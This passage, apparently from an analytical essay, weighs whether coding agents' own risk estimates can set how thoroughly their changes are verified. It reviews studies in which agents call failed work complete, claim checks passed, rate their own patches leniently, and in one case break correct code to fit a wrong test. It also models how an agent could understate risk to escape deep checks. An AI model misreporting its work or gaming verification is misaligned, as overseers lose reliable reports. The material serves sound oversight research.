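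Lower estimates only help identify faulty patches if they fall further for those patches than for sound ones. The new prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally, by 12 points on faulty patches and 11 on sound ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on faulty patches and 5 on sound ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These larger drops on faulty patches suggest that the bug search found real problems, but neither difference was statistically significant. Bug-seeking review also cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

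Asking several models is not an easy fix either, because agreement between them was poor evidence that a patch was sound. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When prompted to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### What a confidence cutoff would let through

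A project could check a patch lightly if the agent's confidence is at least 0.7 and thoroughly otherwise. Averaged over the three models, about 28% of the patches in this study were correct. Under ordinary review, 72% of the failing patches got a confidence of 0.7 or more, so they would have been checked lightly. Under bug-seeking review, the share was 45%.

| Review | Failing patches | Share rated 0.7 or higher | Failing patches checked lightly |
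|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72 | 72% | 52 |
| Bug-seeking | 72 | 45% | 32 |

If all 28 correct patches also passed the cutoff, 52 of the 80 lightly checked patches (65%) would be faulty under ordinary review, and 32 of 60 (53%) under bug-seeking review. These shares would be higher if fewer correct patches passed.

The light checks would catch some of these faults. If 30% of faults can be caught only by the extra checks, as in the earlier examples, lighter checking would let through about 16 of the 52 faults, or about 10 of the 32 with bug-seeking review. Bug-seeking review would prevent about six escapes per 100 patches for an extra $29. That would be well worth the money, but many faulty patches would still get only light checks.

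A weak ranking is also of little use to most projects, whose fault rates are far lower than this benchmark's. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the extra checks cost $20 per change, and each escaped fault costs $5,000. If the agent flags a share t of the faulty changes and a share f of the sound ones for the extra checks, the AUROC of this yes-or-no flag is (1 + t − f) / 2.

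| Policy | t | f | AUROC | Changes checked | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Weak flag | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 404 | $9,920 |
| Strong flag | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 116 | $24,680 |

The weak flag saves $11,920 on checks but gives up $12,000 of protection. A more cautious agent with the same AUROC might flag 70% of faulty changes and 50% of sound ones, for a net gain of $10,920. The agent's estimate would therefore be worth roughly nothing to this project at the AUROC values Kaddour and colleagues found, but an estimate with an AUROC of 0.9 would more than double the net gain.

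### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

Developers who know their agent is overconfident can correct its estimates. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes to convert stated confidence into observed success rates. For GPT's ordinary reviews, it cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking GPT to look for bugs instead reduced the gap only to 0.30.

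The recalibration curve changes the numbers but keeps them in the same order. If a faulty patch has a confidence of 90% and a sound one 80%, recalibration might turn these into 38% and 33%, but the faulty patch would still look safer. Any cutoff that sends the faulty patch for thorough checks would also send the sound one. AUROC depends only on the order, so it stays the same.

When the ranking is close to chance, well-calibrated estimates have to be nearly the same for every patch. GPT's recalibrated estimates would all be close to its 35% success rate, so the project would check almost everything thoroughly. This avoids the damage from false confidence, but the project could have made the same decision from the overall success rate alone.

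Recalibration is more useful when the ranking is good and only the average is wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after GPT's work, the AUROC rose to 0.68, the best in the study, but overconfidence got worse. Correcting the average would give the project a somewhat useful estimate. But they tried several combinations on only 100 tasks, so this one's lead could be due to chance.

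The curve also has to be refitted when the agent or the work changes. A curve fitted when 35% of patches were right will understate the success rate of a better model and overstate that of the original model on harder tasks.

### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

Kaddour and colleagues used a separate copy of the model as the estimator. In practice, it is easier to ask the agent for a risk rating at the end of its own session, but this can make the rating less accurate. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness in three formats:

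- Neutral: the patch appears in a new conversation, in the user's message.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 with neutral presentation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance of ranking a passing and a failing patch in the wrong order was therefore about 1%, 8% and 11%, respectively.

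GPT-5 rated its own patches as more correct when they were presented as its own work, and the increase was larger for failing patches than for passing ones. This makes the bias more damaging than general overconfidence, which recalibration could correct.

Telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. In a related test, where models rated the security risk of insecure patches, changing the stated author usually moved the average rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Placing the patch in the model's own part of the conversation had a much larger effect. Letting models reason more did not consistently improve the ratings. In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that tricked models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own work.

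A project can avoid much of this by copying the patch into a new conversation before asking for a rating. It should also test the rating method on patches the rating model wrote, because testing only on another model's code could hide the problem completely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that imply authorship.

### Why the two studies disagree

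An AUROC of 0.99 would support letting the agent decide how thoroughly to check its changes, but 0.51 to 0.58 would not. Self-attribution can't explain the difference, because the estimators in Kaddour and colleagues' study also judged patches in a fresh context. Neither paper tests the other's setup, but their methods suggest likely reasons for the difference.

Khullar and colleagues asked for each patch in a single pass, with no chance to run the code and revise it. Such patches can contain mistakes that a careful reader notices at once. The agents in the other study worked for up to about 15 minutes per task and could revise as they went. They would have fixed many obvious faults before finishing, leaving the ones that the same model found hard to see.

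The tasks differed too. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that an older, weaker model had failed to solve. For a model like GPT-5, these issues could range from easy to very hard, and a rater can get a high AUROC just by recognizing the hard ones. SWE-bench Pro tasks require larger changes, and the best models of the time solved only 23–44% of them, so there may have been fewer easy tasks to tell apart from hard ones.

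*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. One agent attempted two tasks from the web framework Django ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score.

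This distinction is central to the case for letting the agent choose. A separate model can learn which tasks are difficult, but only the agent's estimate might reveal that a particular attempt rested on a guess, as in the timeout example. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that scored 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only facts available before the agent started. In their own data, early warnings of failure within a single task scored only 0.50 to 0.55, though warnings later in a run were more accurate.

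Kaddour and colleagues' setup is the more realistic of the two for a project deciding whether to accept finished work. Coding agents usually revise their work before submitting it, so the rater has to find the faults that remain.

### Measurements on newer models

The models in both studies predate mid-2026. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models first implemented requests drawn from 140 open-source Python projects. Each model then reviewed 2,180 implementations without being told who wrote them. Each pair of implementations contained one correct and one wrong version, written by the same author for the same request.

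The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct implementations. The best reviewer's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. By the formula above, its AUROC is at most 0.575, close to the results for the older models under ordinary review.

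The experiment paired implementations of the same request, so reviewers couldn't use task difficulty to judge which changes were risky. They might do better on a project's usual mix of changes. The models also gave verdicts instead of probabilities, and most of the code they reviewed came from other models. The experiment therefore measures whether current models can recognize faulty work by reading it. It doesn't test whether an agent's memory of its own session would help.

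Newer agents are also poor at predicting how long their own work will take. In *AgentTime*, a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to forecast how many minutes they would need to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 did better mainly because its average runtime happened to be close to its usual guess. When one task took twice as long as another, the forecast was typically only about 18% higher for Opus 4.8 and 14% higher for GPT-5.5. The study tested forecasts of runtime, not risk, but risk estimates that varied so little between changes would be of little help in deciding which ones to check.

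*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' predicted and actual scores on scientific coding tasks. The agents were overconfident on average, although Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than a large open model. Asking agents to verify their answers did not reduce the error in their predictions, but giving them a tool that scored their work against the reference solution reduced it sharply. Real projects have no reference solution for a new change, but a tool that supplies weaker outside evidence might still help more than a stricter prompt.

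*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models' confidence was reliable for a single requirement but not for a whole patch, because one missed edge case makes the patch fail. If a patch has ten independent requirements and the agent has a 97% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 74% of the time. It may help to ask the agent how confident it is in each requirement and have a reviewer check those with the lowest figures, though this would miss any requirement the agent failed to list.

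### Evidence that agents can do better

Agents can judge their own work fairly well in some other fields. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. Confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but none of the signals tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. A search can end with a page that confirms the answer, while a finished patch may offer nothing comparable. Still, the result suggests asking for an estimate at the end of the work, and using final confidence to decide whether to retry worked better than intervening earlier.

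The strongest evidence for improvement comes from training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. If the stated confidence is c, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the standard version of the reward for a good estimate is

1 − (c − Y)²

The average reward is highest when c, the agent's stated chance of success, equals the true chance. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43. The agent therefore gains from stating accurate estimates, as long as none of its other rewards depend on what it states.

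In one version, the model trained on recorded attempts. The table gives the AUROC on attempts held back from training. The last column shows what remained after Hathidara controlled for how far along the attempt was and how much text the model had produced, since those two facts alone predicted success well.

| Setting | Before training | After training | After training, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
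| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (a simulated online store) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The most confident tenth of steps belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as steps did on average. If coding agents improved as much as the model did in WebShop, their estimates could become valuable for deciding how thoroughly to check their changes.

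Hathidara also trained the model on its own new attempts in ALFWorld. The model tried each task six times so that its attempts could be compared. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, while the task success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the model learning that success was rare. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward.

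Most of that gain came from recognizing which tasks the model would fail. Its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task did not detectably improve in ALFWorld, though it did in the early steps of TextWorld. Training therefore mainly improved the kind of knowledge that a separate risk model could also provide. Hathidara ran one check with a 14-billion-parameter model and tested no coding tasks, so it is unknown whether a leading coding agent would learn more about its own attempts.

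### Task failure, regressions and severity

Most of these coding studies measure whether an agent completed its task, not whether its change caused a regression. A patch that fixes the bug may still break a feature elsewhere in the codebase, while one that only adds a comment fails the task but is very unlikely to cause a regression. An agent could therefore be poor at predicting task failure and better at predicting regressions, or the reverse.

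Cuadron and Gupta's data show how different the two rates can be. Their ten agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. When the agents worked through sequences of 20 requests, a later request broke a previously passing test in 23–43% of sequences. If such breaks were independent and equally likely at every request, roughly 1–3% of requests would cause one. That is close to the 2% fault rate in the earlier examples and far below the failure rate of about 72% in Kaddour and colleagues' study. None of the studies above asked agents to estimate the probability of a regression and compared the estimates with what happened, so the agents' weak results in estimating task failure are only indirect evidence of how well they estimate regression risk.

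The decision rule also depends on L, the loss from an escaped fault, and there is even less evidence on how well agents estimate it. A 10% chance of misplacing a button may justify less checking than a 1% chance of charging customers twice. An agent that ranked these changes only by their chance of failure would put them in the wrong order, even if its probability estimates were perfectly calibrated.

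No published study appears to have tested whether coding agents can estimate how serious the faults in their own changes would be. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies coding agents' operational failures, including data loss and security breaches, by severity, but leaves models that predict such risks to future work. The closest evidence is from Khullar and colleagues, who had models rate the security risk of insecure patches from 0 to 10. The models gave lower ratings when a patch appeared as their own work, but the researchers had no measured losses to compare the ratings with.

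## Whether the checks agents choose expose their mistakes

An agent that misjudges its own risk could still be safe if its tests expose its mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the agent's tests catch 16 of them, only four faulty changes get through, even if the agent misjudged the risk. Agents already work this way to some extent, testing their changes, fixing what fails and submitting once the tests pass. The faults left in a submitted change are mostly ones that those tests missed, so it matters how often tests miss faults and why.

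### Choosing existing tests

In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied five repair agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so this is early evidence. The researchers recorded which existing test files each agent ran and counted a file as relevant if it contained regression tests that the benchmark uses to grade the task.

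| Agent | Tasks on which it ran existing tests | Cases with a relevant test file | How it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | Nearly all | 100% | Runs every test by default |
| Agentless | Nearly all | 45% | Runs tests before writing a patch, then a language model filters them |
| MASAI | Over 85% | 4% | Has no separate step for regression tests |

The other two agents, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, decide their own steps and ran existing tests less often. The only agent with a perfect score made no selection.

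The two low figures may understate how often agents ran useful tests, because SWE-bench's grading covers so few test files and useful tests in other files didn't count. Agents solved more of the tasks on which they ran a relevant file, but this doesn't prove that the tests helped. An agent that has found the right part of the code is more likely both to fix the bug and to pick the tests for it.

Agents also write new tests to reproduce the reported bug. A good test fails before the fix and passes afterward. Ceka and colleagues examined these tests in two agents and found that they triggered the bug only 41–57% of the time. SWE-Agent's patch passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the official tests on 17–26% of the tasks it patched, compared with 4–5% for Agentless. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in newer agents, whose failed patches had usually passed at least one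 of the agent's own test runs.

### Tests that miss the changed code

In real projects, agents often submit no tests. Dipongkor, Moran and colleagues examined 4,387 pull requests in which an agent changed program code and found that 49.6% also changed tests. They ran the test suites of merged pull requests with and without the agents' tests to see what those tests added.

| Merged pull requests with test changes | Java (64) | Python (605) |
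|---|---|---|
| Changed lines run by existing tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Changed lines run after adding the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised the figure | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In Java, many of the other pull requests could not gain coverage because existing tests already ran every changed line. That was true of only 8% of the Python pull requests that showed no gain. In about three-quarters of those Python pull requests, the agent wrote new tests, but they didn't run the uncovered lines.

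Tests were weakest on error handling. They missed 81% of the changed Python lines in blocks that catch errors, and 86% of those in Java, though the Java figure covers only 43 lines. This code runs only when something goes wrong, so a test has to cause a failure deliberately to reach it.

### Failed work that agents call complete

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 long projects, each with 5 to 15 steps. A step might be upgrading a Lua interpreter from version 5.3 to 5.4. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one, and a separate program grades the result, mostly with hidden tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step of a project in 18.5% of its attempts.

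The researchers had a language model label 2,157 of the agents' final reports without seeing the grades. Among failed steps, the reports divided as follows:

- 52% called the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.
- 26% named a specific problem, but the agent stopped anyway.
- 3% gave the time limit as a reason for stopping.
- 19% of the steps had no final report.

Agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

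A clean report, meaning one that called the step complete and named no problem, was only slightly reassuring, since 57% of steps with a clean report had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Agents gave clean reports for 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. A project that ordered extra checks whenever the report wasn't clean would therefore flag 27% of passed steps and 48% of failed ones. That gives an AUROC of about 0.6, the same as the weak flag in the earlier example, which was worth slightly less than checking everything.

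Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps, a higher share than most models. Of its reports that mentioned no gaps, 26% were wrong, compared with an overall failure rate of 43%.

Some of these failures were missed speed targets rather than bugs. About a fifth of the steps asked the agent to make code faster, and the agent failed if its code was not faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the failures on these steps, the output was correct, so an agent that called such a step complete could not have discovered its mistake by testing for correctness.

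*GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models repair or build mods, which are add-ons for existing games such as Minecraft. The agents could read and edit the code but could not start the game, so they could not run the decisive test. Of 1,050 attempts, 617 failed. The agent submitted its work as complete in 432 of those failures (70%), and in at least 191 of the 617 (31%) the agent claimed in its final message that its checks had passed.

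| Model | Failed attempts | Submitted as complete | Claimed that checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 43 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 57 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 125 | 83 | 69 |

The researchers found these claims by searching for set phrases, including statements that the code compiled, so some of the claims were modest and true. They counted claims only in failed attempts, so the counts don't show whether agents made the same claims just as often when they succeeded. If they did, the claims would carry no information about whether an attempt had succeeded.

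In 427 of the failures, the problem appeared only after the game had loaded the mod. Agents had often tested with mocks, simple stand-ins for the game that they wrote themselves. In a mod for the card game Balatro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote code that added three new cards only if a certain part of the mod loader was a function. In the real loader, that part is a table that a program can call like a function, so none of the cards appeared. The code would have passed a test with a mock that had an ordinary function there.

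Few of the failures were regressions. When Shen and colleagues ignored all the tests of existing behavior, no model's success rate rose by more than 3.5 percentage points. Most of the failed mods didn't do what the task required, and rerunning old tests would rarely have exposed that.

*FeatureArc* (2026) compares attempts at the same stage of the same task. The hidden tests for the new feature passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's last self-test had passed, and 47.9% of the time when it had failed. An agent's own test result was therefore a weak predictor of whether the feature worked.

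### Tests that repeat a misreading

Zeng and colleagues attribute many of the false reports of success to agents writing their own tests. An agent bases both the code and the tests on its reading of the specification. If that reading is wrong, the tests contain the same mistake as the code and don't expose it.

A wrong test can even lead an agent to break correct code. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and reversed the order of the arguments for the command that moves messages, so that the code would match a test it had written. The new order violated the command's standard, which was in the agent's workspace. Such cases seem to be uncommon. *TDD-Agent* (2026) attributes less than 10% of failures to agents breaking correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarding a valid test to keep wrong code. In most of the failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed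 the hidden tests.

Tests miss more faults when models write them after the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests models generated after faulty code detected 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests generated independently of the code.

Tests written without seeing the code can still miss its faults if the same model wrote both. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations by the same model. Claude Fable 5's suites rejected only 13% of its own wrong implementations, and just 56% of them accepted the correct human one. The 13% figure comes from only seven projects, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of wrong implementations, but only 42% of them accepted the correct one, so suites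 this strict would stop many faults but also raise many false alarms.

An agent can also identify a risk and still choose a test that misses the mistake. In a September 2026 experiment, the programmer Dan Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the compression format Zstd under about 30 sets of testing instructions, with 160 runs for each. Zstd reads some data in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often got this wrong. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as risky, worked out the correct behavior separately and audited its code. It also wrote a test for the reversal, but the test data was a palindrome, which is the same in either direction, so the faulty program passed.

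That agent judged the risk correctly, and a project that relied on its judgment would have asked for more checking in the right place. But the agent then chose an input that made the check useless.

Telling agents to use a better technique rarely helped. When Luu asked for differential testing, which compares two versions of a program on the same input, agents tended to write the same bug into both. When asked to audit their finished code, they often repeated the original mistake in the audit. Runs with no testing instructions scored above average. Fuzzing with random but well-structured inputs showed promise. Agents did this in 10 of 160 fuzzing runs, and in those they found real bugs about half the time.

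### Checking against an independent reference

Zeng and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same steps. The main difference was that in the successful runs, the agent checked its work against something other than its own expectations.

| Task | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Secure network connections (TLS) | Claude Opus 5.5 built BoGo, an existing conformance suite, and fixed the bugs it exposed | Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, one existing implementation |
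| Reading debugging data (DWARF) | The agent compared two builds of the same programs, in versions 4 and 5 of the format | Claude Fable 5.1 left in an error that this comparison exposes |
| Moving an old application to newer software | The agent compared its version with the original, saw that an unrequested library upgrade had changed behavior, and undid it | GPT-6 Astra made the same upgrade and left it in, which changed how the application handled two requests |

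These are selected examples, and the researchers don't count how often agents found mistakes because they used an independent reference. The TLS case also shows that the reference has to test enough situations. OpenSSL is independent of the agent too, but exchanging messages with one working program tests fewer situations than a suite built to find violations of the standard. Opus had a further advantage because BoGo is one of the benchmark's grading suites.

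Agents can write very effective tests when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a programming problem and one reference solution, and looked for inputs on which other submissions gave wrong results. Among 20,375 submissions, Codex found 589 faulty ones that the official tests had accepted. Five agents together found 906. Since the agents could construct inputs that exposed these faults, much of the weakness of agents' tests in other studies probably comes from uncertainty about the right output.

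For a regression, the old version of the program can often serve as the reference, as in the third example. For a new feature, the only reference may be the request, which the agent may have misread.

### When a tool supplies the list of tests

A tool can at least choose which existing tests the agent runs. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes one for Python. It parses the project and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests belong to which code, partly by matching names such as "test_foo.py" and "foo.py". It then uses these links to write a text file listing the tests related to each source file. After fixing the bug, the agent looks up the files it changed, runs the listed tests and repairs anything that fails.

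The list can leave out tests that the edit affects, because by default the tool picks at most 50 tests and it can't detect links that appear only when the program runs. But the list doesn't depend on what the agent believes its edit might affect.

The main experiment tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three settings: the default prompt, the default prompt with added instructions to write tests before code, and test-first instructions combined with the map.

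| | Default | Instructions only | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30%) | 25 (33%) | 25 (33%) |

The number of broken tests fell by 72% with the map, but the share of patches that broke something did not. That share usually matters more for acceptance, as with Facebook's change recall.

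The drop in broken tests also comes almost entirely from two tasks in the astronomy library Astropy, which account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests. On one, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12. On the other, the default agent broke all 80, while the agent with the map produced no patch and so broke none. Without these two tasks, the rates are about 1.8% for the default prompt and 1.7% with the map. On the 322-test task, the agent with instructions alone broke only four tests, so the map was not needed to avoid breaking most of them.

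The harm from instructions alone is similarly uncertain. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 broken tests, and the default agent had submitted no patch for two of them. Alonso and colleagues suggest that long instructions left less room for useful code in the small model's limited context and encouraged more ambitious edits. This explanation is plausible and fits Luu's finding that telling agents to write tests first did not help. In a second experiment, on 25 tasks with another small model, there were no regressions with or without the map.

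TDAD is therefore a sensible design, but there is little evidence so far that it prevents faulty patches. Even a perfect list of existing tests would not show whether the agent understood a new request. The agent would also still decide what a failure means, and agents sometimes dismiss good evidence. In Multi-step SWE, a type checker flagged 11 methods in code that Claude Fable 5.1 was migrating. The model judged them acceptable, and the step failed.

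### Why the fault and the check fail together

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent's code and tests as prone to common-mode failure, meaning they can fail together because both depend on the agent's interpretation of the task. The paper adds that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the same interpretation, which it could do by reading the first agent's code or explanation. Even with separate contexts, two copies of one model may make some of the same mistakes.

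Writing more tests is of limited use to an agent if the tests repeat its misreading of the request. Suppose its first drafts contain 100 faults, of which 60 are coding slips and 40 come from misreading the request. Its tests catch 54 of the slips and none of the misreadings. After it fixes those, six slips and 40 misreadings remain. More tests based on the same reading can catch at most six more faults, while an independent check that finds only a quarter of the misreadings would catch ten.

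In the decision rule p × m × L > c, the misreading affects both p and m. The agent reports a low p because the change looks right to it. The m of any extra tests is close to zero because the agent would write them to require the same wrong behavior. Persuading the agent that the change is risky would correct only p. The project would then run more tests, and the faulty change would pass them.

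## Incentives when a low risk estimate means less checking

A risk estimate that ranked changes well in a trial could become useless once it determines how thoroughly each change is verified, because a low estimate then leads to lighter checks and quicker acceptance.

### A model of the agent's choice

Suppose an agent earns a reward R when the project accepts its change. The reward might be a score in training or anything else that shapes how the agent behaves later. The change is faulty with probability p. Light checks catch a fault with probability dL and require time and effort cL from the agent. Deep checks catch it with probability dH and require cH. If the checks catch a fault, the agent earns nothing.

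An agent that reports a low risk gets light checks and can expect R(1 − p·dL) − cL. An agent that reports a high risk gets deep checks and can expect R(1 − p·dH) − cH. The gain from the low report is the difference:

G = p·R·(dH − dL) + (cH − cL)

The first part comes from faulty work that passes the light checks but would have failed the deep ones, and the rest is saved effort. Deep checks catch more faults and take more effort, so G is positive for every change. Without some other incentive, the agent does best by always reporting a low risk. The project then receives the same report for sound and faulty changes, and recalibration can't rank changes that all have the same estimate.

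G also grows with p, so the agent gains most from reporting low risk when its change is most likely to be faulty. With R = 10, dL = 0.5, dH = 0.9 and a cost difference of 1, the agent gains 1 from a low report on a change that is certainly sound and 5 on one that is certainly faulty.

Agents do hand in work they know is incomplete, although known faults may be rare because an agent would often fix them. In Multi-step SWE, agents named a specific problem in their final reports for about a quarter of the steps they failed. Those admissions are useful to a project, and this incentive would discourage them.

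### Deterring low reports with random audits

A project can make low reports riskier with random audits, which are full checks of changes picked by chance, whatever their risk estimates. Let a be the share of changes it audits, and assume that an audit finds every fault. Let F be the agent's total loss when an audit finds a fault in a change it rated as low risk, including the reward it would otherwise have kept. Light checks miss a fault with probability 1 − dL, so honesty pays when

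a·F·p·(1 − dL) ≥ p·R·(dH − dL) + (cH − cL)

When a fault is certain, the numbers above give a·F × 0.5 ≥ 5, so a·F must be at least 10. F must therefore be at least 100 (ten times the reward for acceptance) if the project audits 10% of changes, and at least 1,000 if it audits 1%.

Changes that are only somewhat risky need a larger penalty:

| Chance of a fault (p) | Gain from a low report | Smallest a·F that deters it |
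|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 10 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 28 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 208 |

The gain is smaller for these changes, but an audit is also much less likely to find a fault, and the agent still saves the same effort. How far down the table a project needs to go depends on the risk above which its deep checks are worth running. Here the deep checks catch an extra 40% of faults. If they cost $20 and an escaped fault costs $5,000, as in the earlier examples, they are worth running when the risk is above 1%. For the agent to prefer deep checks above that point and light checks below it, a·F must be 208. With 10% audits, F would have to be 208 times the reward for acceptance.

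An easier approach is to make deep checks less of a disadvantage for the agent, for example by leaving most of the waiting time out of its speed score. If that disadvantage falls from 1 to 0.1, an a·F of 28 puts the tipping point at 1%. The project shouldn't remove the disadvantage entirely, though, because an agent that faced audits and lost nothing by requesting deep checks would request them for every change, and its reports would again be uninformative.

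False alarms can have the same effect. If a·F is 208, reporting low risk for a sound change saves the agent 1 but loses it, on average, 208 times the chance that an audit wrongly finds a fault. If that chance is above about 0.5%, the agent does better by requesting deep checks for sound changes too. Flaky failures can outnumber real ones, as they did at Facebook, so a project would have to confirm each fault before penalizing the agent.

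### What inspection games show about audits

Game theorists model similar problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data it reports, as an agent could with its risk estimate.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, the operator has to check 5% of passengers.

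Some passengers still dodge the fare in this model. If everyone paid, checks would bring in no fines, so the operator would save money by stopping them, and dodging would then save passengers money again. A software team faces a similar temptation to stop auditing, because a year of audits that find nothing looks like a waste of money even if the audits prevented the problems they were looking for.

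The inspector can avoid this cycle by committing to a policy in advance. In a model of arms control with occasional false alarms, Avenhaus finds that the inspected state sometimes cheats if the two sides choose their strategies independently, but complies if the inspector credibly announces its strategy first. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) gets a similar result for an inspector who commits to a random schedule, but compliance lasts only while some inspections remain. A project that uses up its monthly audit budget by the 20th has no deterrent for the rest of the month. It can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each change, whether to audit it.

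The audits also have to be unpredictable. Fines covered only about half the cost of Munich's ticket inspectors, and Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognized them. An agent could learn to recognize an audit from an unusual test environment. The project should therefore make the agent's report final before randomly deciding whether to audit the change.

### Auditing the claims that benefit the reporter

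Economists study a related problem called costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm that raises money from an outside investor. Only the firm knows how well its project did, and verifying the result is costly.

If nobody verifies the result, the payment can't depend on what the firm reports, because the firm would always give the report that costs it least. The best contract with fixed rules therefore looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a set amount unless it reports a poor result, in which case it pays less but is audited, because that report saves it money.

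By contrast, a project that lets an agent set its own verification depth checks less when the agent reports a low risk, even though that report saves the agent effort and makes its change more likely to be accepted. If the project followed Townsend's fixed contract exactly, it would verify every claim of low risk and save no verification effort.

Townsend then shows that random verification can do better than the fixed contract. The firm may be audited less often as long as the threat of an audit still deters lying. With severe enough penalties, audits can be extremely rare, but they can't stop entirely because nothing would then discourage lying.

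This result may be hard to apply to coding agents. If audits are very rare, an agent may rarely be penalized in training and so learn little from the penalty. An audit also can't distinguish a lie from bad luck. If an agent honestly and correctly reports a 0.5% risk on thousands of changes, some of them will still be faulty, and it will sometimes receive the full penalty.

### Scoring the estimate itself

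A project could reward accurate estimates instead of penalizing faults. A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, traces the idea to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. A rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying $5 for every forecast doesn't punish honesty but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

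Hathidara's training reward was a form of the Brier rule. Written as a penalty, the rule makes an agent that reports a risk r lose k(r − Y)², where Y is 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and k sets how much the score matters. If the true risk is p, the expected loss is

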